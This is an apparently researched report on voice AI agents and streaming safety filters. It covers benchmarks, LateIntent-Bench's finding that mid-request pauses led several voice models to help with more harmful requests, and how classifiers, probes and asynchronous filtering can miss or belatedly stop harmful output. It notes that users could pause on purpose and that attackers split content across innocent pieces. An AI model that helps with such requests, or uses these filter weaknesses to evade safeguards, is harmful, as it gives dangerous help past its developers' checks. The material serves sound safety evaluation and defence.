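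Tasks with several steps are harder for voice models than single questions. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on 278 customer-service tasks that required them to follow company rules and use software while talking to a simulated caller. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. In March 2026 the voice agents completed 31 to 51% with clean audio, and 26 to 38% with background noise and varied accents. On a newer version of the test, Artificial Analysis now reports 75% for Gemini 4 Live and 83% for Phonic 1.1. The two versions may differ in difficulty, so these newer scores can't safely be compared with GPT-5's 85% in text.

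A model can also respond at the right moment but with poor content. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 full-duplex models on whether they spoke, waited or stopped at the right moment, and separately on whether what they said next made sense. For instance, a model that stops when someone interrupts should adapt its answer to the interruption when it resumes. The models were weak at the reasoning required after a well-timed action. *DuplexWorld* (2026) cites a similar result from another benchmark, EVA-Bench, in which no system did well on both task accuracy and the experience of the conversation.

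Users may push companies towards speed anyway. For *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), Artificial Analysis paid people to talk to two unnamed models about the same errand, such as ordering takeaway food, and to pick the one they preferred. Models that started replying sooner tended to be more popular. The most popular in August, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at its minimal setting, completed 74.6% of the tasks that required an action, against 94.7% for the most successful model. Some conversations sounded as though the action had gone through when it had failed, so participants would have had no reason to mark the model down for the failure.

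However, a model can be both fast and successful. On the current leaderboard, Grok Voice 3.0 and Gemini 3.8 Live are nearly as popular as that model and complete about 95% of the tasks.

### Handing hard questions to a slower model

One remedy is to delegate hard questions to a stronger model, as GPT-Live does. That model was GPT-5.5 at launch, and developers can now use GPT-6 Astra or another company's model. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to fit all its best reasoning into a model that must produce sound on time.

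*One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that GPT-Live-1 at its high setting answered 84.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 45.3% for Advanced Voice Mode, the system it replaced. On questions that required finding obscure facts on the web, GPT-Live-1 scored 75.2% and Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.7%. Delegation doesn't account for all of the improvement, because GPT-Live-1 also benefits from two years of general progress since the GPT-4o-era model that the old system used.

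An earlier test in VERA used LiveAnswer, a system Lin and colleagues built in which GPT-5 did the reasoning and a faster model, Llama 3.3, turned it into speech as it arrived. LiveAnswer solved 59.1% of the maths problems, nearly ten times GPT-realtime's score but 15.7 points below GPT-5's own score in text. Since GPT-5 did the reasoning in both cases, much of the loss came from the retelling. LiveAnswer was also more prone than other systems to state unsupported facts and contradict itself. In the section of the test that required repeating exact wording from a long document, it scored 0.2%, while GPT-5 in text scored above 80%. Newer systems may retell answers more faithfully, but a dose, a flight number or the word "not" can still be lost when one model puts another's answer into speech.

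Delegation doesn't eliminate waiting either. LiveAnswer took 10.5 seconds to begin speaking, mostly because of slow speech recognition, and more than a minute to finish reasoning and speaking. Uberti and Malkani write that GPT-Live's voice model "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response". To shorten the wait, OpenAI opens a session with the stronger model as soon as the conversation starts and gives it the context before anyone has asked a hard question. The engineers also adjusted how much reasoning the stronger model does and how much it may write. Both adjustments can save time but make the answer worse. Users can choose between Instant, Medium and High reasoning in ChatGPT, and developers face a similar choice. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 74.5% on the customer-service tasks when it delegated to GPT-6 Astra at medium effort and 59.3% when it delegated to another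 model, Sol, at low effort. The first sound came a tenth of a second sooner with Sol.

Delegating to a stronger model can also fail before that model's result arrives. The voice model first has to identify the question as hard. If it classifies a question about two medicines as easy, it will answer without the stronger model. When it does delegate, it has to say something during the wait. It can safely say "Let me check that", but if it says "Those are usually fine together, but let me check", it has given an unchecked answer, and the person may be satisfied and hang up before the correction comes.

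### Reasoning while someone is talking

Another remedy is for voice models to reason while the user talks. Most full-duplex models spend that time producing silence markers, which add nothing to the reply. *The Silent Thought* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) presents a method called FLAIR that fills the time with hidden reasoning instead.

At each step, the model calculates how likely every word in its vocabulary is to come next. It then blends the numerical representations of these words in proportion to their likelihood and uses the blend as input to the next step. Because the blend doesn't have to match any one word, the model can keep several possibilities open while the question is still coming in. To teach it which blends are useful, the researchers used a second model that had access to the entire conversation, including the reply. The first model learned to produce similar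 blends from only what it had received so far, and the researchers then discarded the second.

Hidden reasoning helped most on questions that required thought. Accuracy on MMSU, a multiple-choice test of understanding and reasoning in speech, rose from 50.2% to 56.2%. It also rose on a set of simple factual questions, from 73.0% to 78.0%, but fell from 53.8% to 51.2% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, as longer reasoning can't supply facts the model never learned. Some turn-based models still did better, including Kimi-Audio with 62.2% on MMSU. Wu and colleagues state that the method adds no latency, but in their measurements the gap before a reply grew from 0.33 to 0.39 seconds, a difference few users would notice.

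FLAIR can think only while the user is speaking, so a short question like "Can I take both?" gives it about a second. The decisive word may also come at the end, after most of the thinking is over. The hidden reasoning consists of blends of numbers, so a filter or a human reviewer can't read it to catch a mistake before the model says it aloud, as they might with a written chain of reasoning.

Other methods let the model think during its own turn. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) describes two such systems. Speech takes longer to play than to generate, so STITCH reasons about the next part of its answer while the listener hears the current one. Mind-Paced Speaking uses one module to reason and another to talk, and the talking module starts from preliminary thoughts. Du, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-while-speaking*, trained a model to insert reasoning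 steps into its speech and reported a 13% improvement on maths and logic benchmarks, with replies that still began at once. All of these methods improve the later parts of an answer more than its opening. A model that opens with "Yes, that's safe" may then reach the opposite conclusion and have to contradict itself.

### When the revealing words come last

A full-duplex model can start answering before the user has finished the request, and the rest of the request may be what shows that it is harmful. *When Intent Arrives Late* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) introduced LateIntent-Bench to measure how models behave in this situation.

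The benchmark contains 98 matched pairs of requests. Both requests in a pair open with the same words, and only the ending makes one harmless and the other harmful. For example, "Could you help me draft a news piece about" might be followed by a school fair or by an invented attack meant to start a panic. The researchers took the harmful aims from an existing collection covering ten categories, and used an automatic filter to check that each opening was ambiguous on its own. They synthesised every request in a single voice, with 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds of silence just before the words that reveal the aim, which produced 784 recordings. They tested four open models on every recording, for a total of 3,136 sessions.

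For each session, the researchers recorded whether the model started to speak before the revealing words and whether it went on to help. The model counted as helping if it accepted the aim of the request and began to assist, even if it only asked a clarifying question in order to proceed or didn't finish the task. Another AI model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, made these judgments from the text that accompanied the speech. On a repeated set, its judgments matched 97.6% of the time, so they were consistent, though not necessarily correct.

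This table compares no pause with the longest one. The last four columns give the number of requests, out of 98, with which each model helped:

| Model | Started early, 1.5 s pause | Harmful, no pause | Harmful, 1.5 s pause | Harmless, no pause | Harmless, 1.5 s pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 64% | 59 | 72 | 97 | 98 |
| Moshi | 36% | 31 | 42 | 60 | 58 |
| VoiceChat-11B | 42% | 3 | 12 | 75 | 79 |
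| FLM-Audio | 96% | 45 | 18 | 71 | 37 |

After the longest pause, PersonaPlex, Moshi and VoiceChat-11B helped with more harmful requests and about as many harmless ones as before. FLM-Audio helped with far fewer harmful requests, but its help with harmless ones also fell by nearly half, so it had largely stopped being useful rather than become safer. The matched pairs were designed to detect this.

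Longer pauses inevitably lead to some increase in early starts, because they give the model more time to start early. The length of pause that led to frequent early starts varied by model. PersonaPlex and Moshi often started during a half-second pause. VoiceChat-11B never did, but with a one-second pause it started early in 41% of sessions. FLM-Audio usually waited through a one-second pause but hardly ever through a pause of 1.5 seconds.

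A model's impatience could have two explanations. The silence might disturb it wherever it falls, or the trouble might come from not yet knowing what the user wants. To separate them, Xiao and colleagues moved the pause. They picked 25 harmful requests whose purpose became clear before the last words, and made a version with 1.5 seconds of silence after that point. The table shows how many of the 25 each model helped with:

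| Model | No pause | Pause before the purpose is clear | Pause after the purpose is clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 13 | 20 | 15 |
| Moshi | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| VoiceChat-11B | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| FLM-Audio | 13 | 5 | 13 |

When the pause came later, all four models started early as often as they did with no pause. Help with harmful requests also returned to its original level in FLM-Audio, and most of the way in PersonaPlex and VoiceChat-11B. For Moshi, the position of the pause made a difference of one request. The control is convincing about when the models start to speak, but its evidence about how much they help rests on a handful of cases.

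The main result also rests on small counts. VoiceChat-11B's rate of helping with harmful requests quadrupled, from 3.1% to 12.2%, but that is an increase from 3 requests to 12. Moshi's rise from 31 to 42, taken alone, could plausibly be chance. Rises in three models are stronger evidence than a rise in one, but the sizes of the increases remain uncertain.

Starting early also doesn't necessarily lead a model to help with harmful requests. After a half-second pause, PersonaPlex started early in a third of its sessions, yet it helped with 58 harmful requests, one fewer than without a pause. FLM-Audio started early almost every time at the longest pause and helped least. The measure counts any speech as an early start, which might include a brief "mm hmm". A model that has already said "Sure, I can help with that" may be less likely to refuse, which could explain the harmful help, but the published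 figures don't link early starts to help within individual sessions.

The models in this test are also far behind the ones most people talk to. On the spoken reasoning questions, Moshi scores 4%, FLM-Audio 16% and PersonaPlex 19%. PersonaPlex helped with 60% of the harmful requests even without a pause, so it was not very cautious to begin with. Xiao and colleagues did not test GPT-Live or Gemini 4 Live, which may wait longer or recover better once the request is complete. Real pauses also sound different from digital silence. People breathe, say "um" or let their voice trail off, and any of these could help a model detect that more is coming.

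VoiceChat-11B's results are still a reason to run the same test on commercial systems. The system looked by far the safest of the four when requests were uninterrupted, and a standard safety test would have covered only those requests. People often pause mid-sentence to find a word, and someone who wanted a harmful answer could learn to pause on purpose.

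## How can a filter judge an answer that is not finished?

A filter can still stop a model that has begun a harmful answer, but in a live conversation it usually has to decide before the answer is complete. Engineers call such a filter a streaming classifier. Its task is hard because later words can change the meaning of earlier ones. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "how to overdose", a phrase a filter may block even in an answer about preventing overdoses. A harmful answer can also begin harmlessly. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) quotes one that condemns poaching and then, after a "However", offers a guide for anyone determined to do it.

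### When the filter runs

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, have a simple notation for the options. A user sends a request x, and the model produces an answer y made of T tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A schedule Γ lists the points at which the filter runs, counted in tokens:

Γ(every token) = (1, 2, …, T)

Γ(every sentence) = (τ₁, τ₂, …, τ_N), where τᵢ is the last token of sentence i

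Γ(whole answer) = (T)

The filter can check an answer after every token, after every sentence or only at the end. An answer of 200 tokens in ten sentences would get 200 checks, ten checks or one. At each check, the filter estimates the probability that the request and the answer so far are unsafe, and flags the answer if the estimate reaches a threshold, η. Checking every token gives the earliest possible warning, but most of those checks are of text that breaks off mid-sentence. A single check at the end covers the whole answer but comes too late to stop anything already released.

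*NExT-Guard* (2026) tests streaming filters under the usual rule that an answer counts as unsafe if the filter triggers at any time. The next check can overturn a verdict of "safe", but the answer ends as soon as the filter judges it unsafe, so one misjudged fragment out of 200 is enough to cut off a harmless answer.

### Why whole-answer filters misread fragments

The easiest way to build a streaming filter is to run a filter designed for whole answers on each fragment as if the fragment were complete. Li and colleagues name two toolkits that do this, from ProtectAI and GuardrailsAI. To measure how much this hurts performance, they trained three sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model to classify whole answers, then ran the same models on growing fragments. They also trained new versions, called the Streaming Content Monitor, specifically for fragments.

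The table gives their results as macro F1, in per cent. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are harmful with the share of harmful answers that the filter flags. Macro F1 averages that score with the equivalent one for harmless answers.

| Size of model | Whole answers | Fragments, same model | Fragments, Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
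| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

The largest model flagged answers too readily when it read them in fragments, even though Li and colleagues required up to ten alarms before stopping an answer, using whichever number worked best. It flagged 37% of harmless answers, compared with 7% when it read them whole, and 98% of harmful ones, compared with 92%.

In the researchers' full collection, 37% of the harmless answers and 99% of the harmful ones were replies to harmful requests. A rule that flagged every reply to a harmful request would therefore have scored almost exactly the same as the largest model. This may be a coincidence, since the middle-sized model flagged only 21% of harmless answers. But it is what one would expect from a filter that reacts to the subject of a conversation before it is clear whether the answer is harmful.

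A test by Yu and colleagues also supports this. They ran two filters from the same family on answers that included the model's written reasoning, and counted a harmless answer as flagged if any fragment triggered the filter. The filter designed for whole answers flagged 45% of the harmless answers, and the one designed for streaming flagged 13%.

Training a filter on fragments requires labels for fragments, but most datasets label only whole answers. Copying the final label back to every fragment doesn't work, because harmful and harmless answers often start with the same words. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predict, Don't React* that this would mark openings such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever an unsafe answer started with them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that if a harmful and a harmless answer share an opening,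 ordinary training pushes the filter to give that opening a 50% chance of harm, even though the opening itself is harmless.

### Labelling the harmful words

The Streaming Content Monitor avoids this problem by giving every word its own label. Li and colleagues gathered about 29,000 requests and answers and had a language model judge each sentence. They then labelled the nouns, verbs, adjectives and other content words in the harmful sentences as harmful, leaving out function words such as prepositions. They had first asked a strong model to pick out the harmful words directly, but the results were poor. The labels are still rough, and "bucket" counts as harmful in a sentence about mixing dangerous chemicals in a bucket.

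During training, one part of the monitor scores each token from the text so far, and another scores the whole answer from its last token. Training penalises the monitor when the whole-answer part scores an answer as harmful but the token part has scored none of its tokens as harmful. This teaches the token part something about how answers tend to end. After training, the researchers discard the whole-answer part.

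The monitor stops an answer once it has counted k harmful tokens. Raising k increased the share of stopped answers that were harmful from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful answers the monitor caught from about 99% to 91%. An operator can pick a low k for a children's service and a higher one for a customer helpline. On average, the monitor needed only the first 18% of an answer's tokens.

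Alibaba's Qwen team offers both kinds of filter, so its models are a common basis for comparison. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3Guard-Gen processes a complete answer and generates its classification as text, while Qwen3Guard-Stream has an extra component that classifies each token as it arrives. Both can classify text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and in strict mode controversial text counts as unsafe.

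Kavumba and colleagues describe the streaming version's training as boundary detection. The labels stay "safe" until the earliest token at which the answer becomes unsafe, and change from there on, so a harmless opening is not labeled unsafe because of what follows. Finding the exact boundary takes a lot of work, however, and its position depends on how a particular model splits text into tokens, so the labels are hard to reuse for a different model.

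### Forecasting where an answer is heading

A boundary detector waits, by design, until the harm is in the text. Kavumba and colleagues built a filter called StreamGuard that instead estimates how harmful the finished answer is likely to be. The value it tries to predict is

V(x, y₁…y_t) = E[ O(x, y₁…y_t + continuation) ]

Here y₁…y_t is the answer so far. O is a judge, in practice another filter, that takes the request and a completed answer and gives a harm score from 0 to 1. E is the average over all plausible continuations.

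Nobody can list every continuation, so the researchers sampled them. Four language models each wrote four continuations of every fragment, and Qwen3Guard scored the 16 completed answers. The average score became the fragment's training target. If 12 of the 16 scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the target would be 0.75. An opening such as "The" gets a low target because most of its continuations are harmless, even if the actual answer turned out to be harmful. The first words of dangerous instructions get a high target before any dangerous detail appears.

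All this sampling happens during training. StreamGuard learns to predict the average directly from the text, and the filters the researchers timed took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision.

StreamGuard's largest version was tested on 813 unsafe answers from the Qwen team's collection, which marks the sentence where each answer becomes unsafe. It flagged 92.6% of them on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9% (about 40 answers). Qwen3Guard-Stream, at the same size, flagged 89.9% on time and 2.2% late, and missed 7.9% (about 64 answers).

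The test counts a flag as "on time" if it comes by the end of the unsafe sentence, which is generous because the sentence may already have given its instructions. The unsafe sentence came first in 91% of the answers, so the test is a poor guide to how well a filter catches harm that appears later. The collection contains no harmless answers, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored 100%. On a separate set of harmless answers that resemble unsafe ones, StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% and its rival 4.6%, so StreamGuard's better detection did not come from flagging more freely.

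The researchers also tried other ways of turning the 16 scores into a target:

| Target | On time | Missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of the scores | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Average | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Lowest of the scores | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

The choice of target determines how pessimistic the filter is. If the target is the highest score, a single bad continuation is enough to make a fragment look dangerous. The forecast also depends on which models write the continuations. StreamGuard flagged 93.8% on time when Llama 3 8B wrote them all and 85.9% when Qwen2.5 7B did. A cautious assistant may turn a worrying opening into a refusal more often than either of those models would, so a filter trained on their continuations could cut it off for harmful content it would not have produced.

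Wang and colleagues forecast the rest of an answer to check whether a filter was right to flag it. Their system starts with a small version of Qwen3Guard-Stream that they trained further. When this filter flags a token, a second component predicts the rest of the answer in outline, reasons about the whole and gives its own verdict. The system stops the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe". In tests on sensitive but harmless requests, the original small filter wrongly refused 28.4% of answers, while the new system wrongly refused 7.2%. But the model keeps producing its answer while the second component reasons, so a harmful answer can run longer before the system stops it.

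### Waiting for the end of a sentence

Yu and colleagues' filter, SentGuard, runs once per sentence. They trained it on 62,000 full and partial conversations. For unsafe answers, they took most of the fragments from around the first unsafe sentence, so that the filter would learn to recognise when an answer becomes unsafe.

Averaged over five tests, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless ones. On individual tests, it caught between 83.5% and 98.3% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged up to 15.2% of harmless ones. A false-alarm rate of 15.2% would be intolerable in a service where nearly every answer is harmless, although the tests contain more sensitive material than everyday conversation does.

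On one test, SentGuard caught 88.7% of unsafe answers within two sentences when it had been trained on both partial and full answers, compared with 61.3% when it had been trained only on full ones. Yu and colleagues argue that training on partial answers did not just make the filter more inclined to flag, because the version trained on both was still ahead after four sentences. But that comparison counts only the unsafe answers caught, and a filter that was just more inclined to flag could also stay ahead. The size of the underlying model hardly mattered. On their own test, versions with between 3 and 30 billion parameters all caught about 90% of unsafe answers within two sentences.

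Yu and colleagues worked only with text, and their method uses punctuation to find the end of a sentence. They note that speech has no explicit sentence boundaries. A filter for a voice system would have to infer them from a transcript or from the sound, and in GPT-Live the transcript of the newest message is provisional.

### Reading the model's own activations

The filters so far are separate models that read the text. A probe is a much smaller filter that reads the numbers the answering model computes while it produces the text. These numbers, called activations, exist at every layer of the model for every token. A linear probe multiplies each of them by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

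p(harmful) = σ(Wψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, W holds the weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Because the model has already interpreted the text, the probe needs very little extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate language model takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

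Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic made two changes to the usual training. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one stray high score could not flag a whole answer. They also gave most weight to the positions that the probe scored as most suspicious. As a result, the probe is barely penalized for scoring a harmless opening as harmless, even if the answer turns harmful later. It is penalized heavily for a confident alarm in a harmless answer, because a single flag ends the answer.

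This probe became the first stage of Constitutional Classifiers++, the system that Anthropic described in January 2026. The name refers to the "constitution", a written set of rules from which the developers generate training examples. The system works in three steps:

1. The probe scores every exchange while Claude, Anthropic's model, is producing the answer.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a costlier classifier, a specially trained version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5.
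3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

For a month from December 1, 2025, Anthropic tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. A false alarm from the probe uses some computing time but doesn't interrupt the user, so the system can tolerate many of them.

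Anthropic compared four versions. The compute column sets the oldest one to 100, and the last column counts serious weaknesses per million attempts by people whom Anthropic paid to break the filters:

| Version | Compute | Traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
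| Two stages, both language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The final system uses about a fortieth of the compute of the single filter in the second row. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic had published for its original system. The improvement is smaller than that comparison may suggest, because two of the final system's predecessors refused less traffic than it does. The 0.05% also includes any correct refusals, so the false-alarm rate must be lower.

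Reading the request and the answer together helped against two kinds of attack. In one, attackers spread harmful content across pieces that look innocent separately. In the other, they have the model disguise its answer so that it makes sense only alongside the request. In 1,736 hours of attempts against the final system, attackers found one serious weakness but no method that worked on all eight test questions. The filters look only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their 0.05% can't be fairly compared with SentGuard's 7.41%, which covers many kinds of harm on deliberately difficult tests.

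A weakness of any two-stage design is that the second stage never checks what the first lets through. *PGuard* (2026), which presents a set of probes from a team at Alibaba, found that adding a second stage raised the average score on a test of attacks from 95.2 to 96.7, entirely by removing false alarms. On ordinary requests, the second stage cut the share of blocked answers from 0.215% to 0.056%.

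Probes also overreact to vocabulary. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that a few high-scoring technical terms could make a probe flag a harmless discussion among experts. They trained a probe to judge an exchange by its eight most suspicious 16-token stretches, so that one high-scoring stretch was no longer enough to trigger a flag. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes did.

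Probes are attractive for voice systems because, unlike text filters, they don't need a transcript. A probe could in principle read the activations of a speech-to-speech model directly, perhaps even the hidden reasoning of a model like FLAIR. This is speculation for now, since Cunningham et al. and He et al. tested their probes on text, and the Alibaba team used text and images.

### How much accuracy does streaming cost?

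Two of the papers ran Qwen3Guard's whole-answer and streaming versions, both with 8 billion parameters, against a streaming filter of their own. These are average F1 scores, in per cent:

| Tests | Qwen3Guard-Gen, whole answers | Qwen3Guard-Stream | New streaming filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tests, Kavumba and colleagues | 83.6 | 80.4 | 81.9 (StreamGuard) |
| Eight tests, *PGuard* | 86.6 | 83.0 | 86.0 (PGuard) |

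The whole-answer version scores about three points higher than the streaming version in both rows. Timing alone can't explain the gap, because the whole-answer version generates its verdict as text, while the streaming version classifies each token with an added component. The gap is also small compared with the differences between whole-answer filters, whose averages on the eight tests ranged from 76.9 to 88.1. Replacing a mediocre whole-answer filter with a good streaming one would therefore improve accuracy.

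PGuard scores within a point of the whole-answer filter. A version that reads the same older model as Qwen3Guard scored 85.8, so the newer model that PGuard reads, Qwen3.5-9B, does not seem to explain the result.

Li and colleagues' experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of timing, since they ran identical models on whole answers and on fragments. The largest model scored 14 points lower on fragments, and the monitor trained on fragments made up the whole difference. So most of the loss came from training for the wrong task. The monitor also finished almost five points ahead of the whole-answer model, which is harder to believe, because having less of the answer can't be an advantage. The 7-billion-parameter whole-answer model did worse than the 1.5-billion one, which suggests that its training went badly. The monitor also does worse on other material. In the eight tests reported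 in *PGuard*, it scored 97.3 on Li and colleagues' own collection and 78.2 on average.

Streaming doesn't always produce more false alarms either. Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 1.0% of harmless answers from ordinary use, while the whole-answer version flagged 2.2%. But the streaming version probably missed more harmful answers, since its F1 was lower on the harmful tests. Wang and colleagues tested much smaller versions of both filters on trickier requests, and there streaming produced more wrongful refusals, 28.4% compared with 17.1% for whole answers. The large streaming filter's rate was 11.4%, lower than both.

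Results on timing are harder to compare, because each paper has its own measure:

| Filter | How early it flagged harmful answers | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | After 18% of the tokens, on average | 2–4% |
| StreamGuard | 92.6% by the end of the unsafe sentence | 4.5% |
| SentGuard | 90.5% within two sentences | 7.4% |
| PGuard | 86.3% of those it caught, within the first 10% of tokens | 2–3% |

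PGuard's figure leaves out the harmful answers it never caught, while StreamGuard's and SentGuard's include them. The harmless answers in the tests also vary, from everyday chat to passages chosen because they resemble harmful ones. The tests are easier for all these filters than the table suggests, because most of the harmful answers reply to openly harmful requests and turn harmful almost at once. An answer that follows an innocent question and turns harmful only in its eighth sentence would be a harder test.

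### False alarms over many checks

A filter that runs more often has more chances to be wrong. If each check wrongly flags harmless text with probability p, and the errors are independent, the share of harmless answers that get at least one flag in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1%, a single check flags one harmless answer in a thousand. Checking after each of ten sentences flags 1% of harmless answers, and checking after each of 200 tokens flags 18%. In a long phone call where the assistant produces 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 63%. For 200 checks to have the same overall error rate as one, each could be wrong only once in 200,000 times. Wald's sequential test accounts for repeated checks when setting its bounds, unlike a filter whose threshold was chosen for a single check.

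Real checks aren't independent, because each one reads the same text as the one before it, plus one token. If the word "overdose" triggers one check, it will probably trigger the next. Errors also cluster by subject, so a chemistry lesson may set off many false alarms while a chat about football sets off none. If the checks on each answer always agreed, 200 of them would flag the same share of harmless answers as a single check, 0.1%. The actual share is somewhere between that and 18%.

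Kavumba and colleagues require two consecutive flags before an answer counts as unsafe, a rule they took from Qwen3Guard-Stream. How much this helps depends on the kind of error. In the table below, 0.1% of checks on harmless text are wrong in both columns. In the last column, however, the false flags arrive in runs that average 20 tokens:

| When the filter stops the answer | Harmless answers stopped, independent errors | Harmless answers stopped, errors in runs |
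|---|---|---|
| First flag in 10 sentence checks | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| First flag in 200 token checks | 18% | 1.1% |
| Second flag anywhere in 200 token checks | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Two flags in a row in 200 token checks | 0.02% | 1.0% |

Requiring two flags in a row almost eliminates isolated errors but adds a delay of one token. It does little when the filter consistently misclassifies the subject. Fixing that requires better training or another check that makes different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked well.

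Measurements in *PGuard* confirm that flags persist. Among the answers flagged by the versions that average over recent tokens, more than 95% contained an unbroken run of at least 20 suspicious tokens. The versions that judge each token separately were less steady: 60 to 69% of their flagged answers had a run of 50. All these answers were responses to risky requests, so most of the flags were probably correct, and false alarms may come in shorter runs. SentGuard's 7.41% needs no adjustment because it already counts every harmless answer that the filter flagged at any point.

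### Harm that no fragment shows

Suppose the person with the two medicines asks whether to take them together, and the assistant replies that both are sold without a prescription, that each is safe for most adults at the dose on the packet, and that many people keep both at home. All of this may be true. But if the two medicines interact dangerously, the person can still form the false and harmful belief that they are safe to take together, because the answer didn't mention the interaction.

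A medical answer can leave out a necessary warning without containing a dangerous word or a false statement, so a filter that checks each token or each sentence will not catch the omission. The filter cannot treat the warning as missing while the assistant is still talking, because it may come in the next sentence. Flagging its absence early would cut off every answer that puts its warnings last. Only a check on the whole answer can establish the omission, and the filter needs medical knowledge to recognise it.

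Forecasting the rest of an answer does not ensure that a filter will catch a missing warning. StreamGuard was trained on Qwen3Guard's judgments of completed answers, which follow a list of harms such as violence, self-harm, illegal acts and the exposure of personal data. The list has no category for an unintended mistake about two medicines, or for a comparison of two savings accounts that mentions only the advantages of one, so a filter could apply it perfectly and still pass both answers.

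In a live conversation, a complete and careful answer can mislead if the user interrupts it. If the assistant saves the warning for its last sentence and the user says "Great, thanks" after the second sentence, a full-duplex model will probably stop talking. Someone checking the full written answer would find nothing wrong with it, even though the user never heard the warning.

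## How much does the listener hear before a filter can stop it?

A filter can correctly identify a harmful answer after the listener has already heard the harmful part. The exposure window is the time a user can see or hear harmful output before a filter stops it. Its length depends on whether the system holds back output until the filter has approved it and, in speech, on how far the model generates ahead of what the listener is hearing.

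### Holding words back or releasing them at once

A system can hold output back until a filter has passed it (buffered filtering) or release it at once while the filter checks it in parallel (asynchronous filtering). Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure, cloud services that companies use to run AI models, offer both. By default they buffer, collecting a chunk of text and sending it on only if it passes the filter.

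The asynchronous modes differ more. This table compares them as AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* and Microsoft's *Content streaming* describe them (AWS is Amazon's cloud business):

| | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|
| What may reach the user first | Chunks with inappropriate content, until the scan finishes | Some harmful passages that the default mode would have stopped |
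| How late the filter may be | No limit given | Within about 1,000 characters of the harmful content |
| What happens then | The filter blocks later chunks | The stream stops |
| What else the customer may lose | Masking of sensitive information | Microsoft's copyright commitment, for text flagged late |

Masking replaces something like a phone number with a placeholder, which is only possible before the text goes out.

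Microsoft's 1,000 characters are about 175 words, and its sample of an asynchronous stream suggests that most of that text can go out before the filter stops it. In the sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", the model starts to recite them, and the first verdict shown covers 991 characters. Verdicts apply only to text that the service has already sent, so all 991 characters had gone out before the stream stopped.

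Both of Azure's modes work on text alone, but a developer could build a cascaded voice system by having another model read an Azure text model's answer aloud. At 15 characters a second, a normal speaking pace, 1,000 characters take 67 seconds to read. The listener might not hear all of that before the filter acts, because the text model can write much faster than the voice can read. If it wrote five times as fast, and the filter took the full 1,000 characters to flag a harmful phrase, the listener would hear the phrase only if it came in roughly the first 250 characters of the answer.

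Microsoft recommends asynchronous filtering for uses such as internal development tools, where speed matters and the application can remove text after showing it. It recommends buffering for applications that "cannot handle retroactive content removal". A chatbot can sometimes delete a paragraph before the user reads it, but a voice system can't delete what someone has heard, so by Microsoft's criterion it should buffer.

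Microsoft was more cautious about asynchronous filtering when it first introduced the feature. *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* (Zarfati, 2023) restricted it to approved customers with uses such as summarisation, search and code generation, and warned that some harmful content might get through. An older version of Microsoft's guide, *Content filtering*, still listed it as a preview for approved customers. Any customer can now turn it on. The 1,000-character window is the same in both versions of the guide, so Microsoft has widened access without promising faster filtering decisions.

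Buffering doesn't guarantee that a filter has checked everything. If Azure's filter is down or can't finish in time, the request goes through unfiltered, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The results then include an error message, but the application has to check for it. A buffered filter also can't take back a chunk it has already released, so it offers little protection when only a later sentence reveals the harm.

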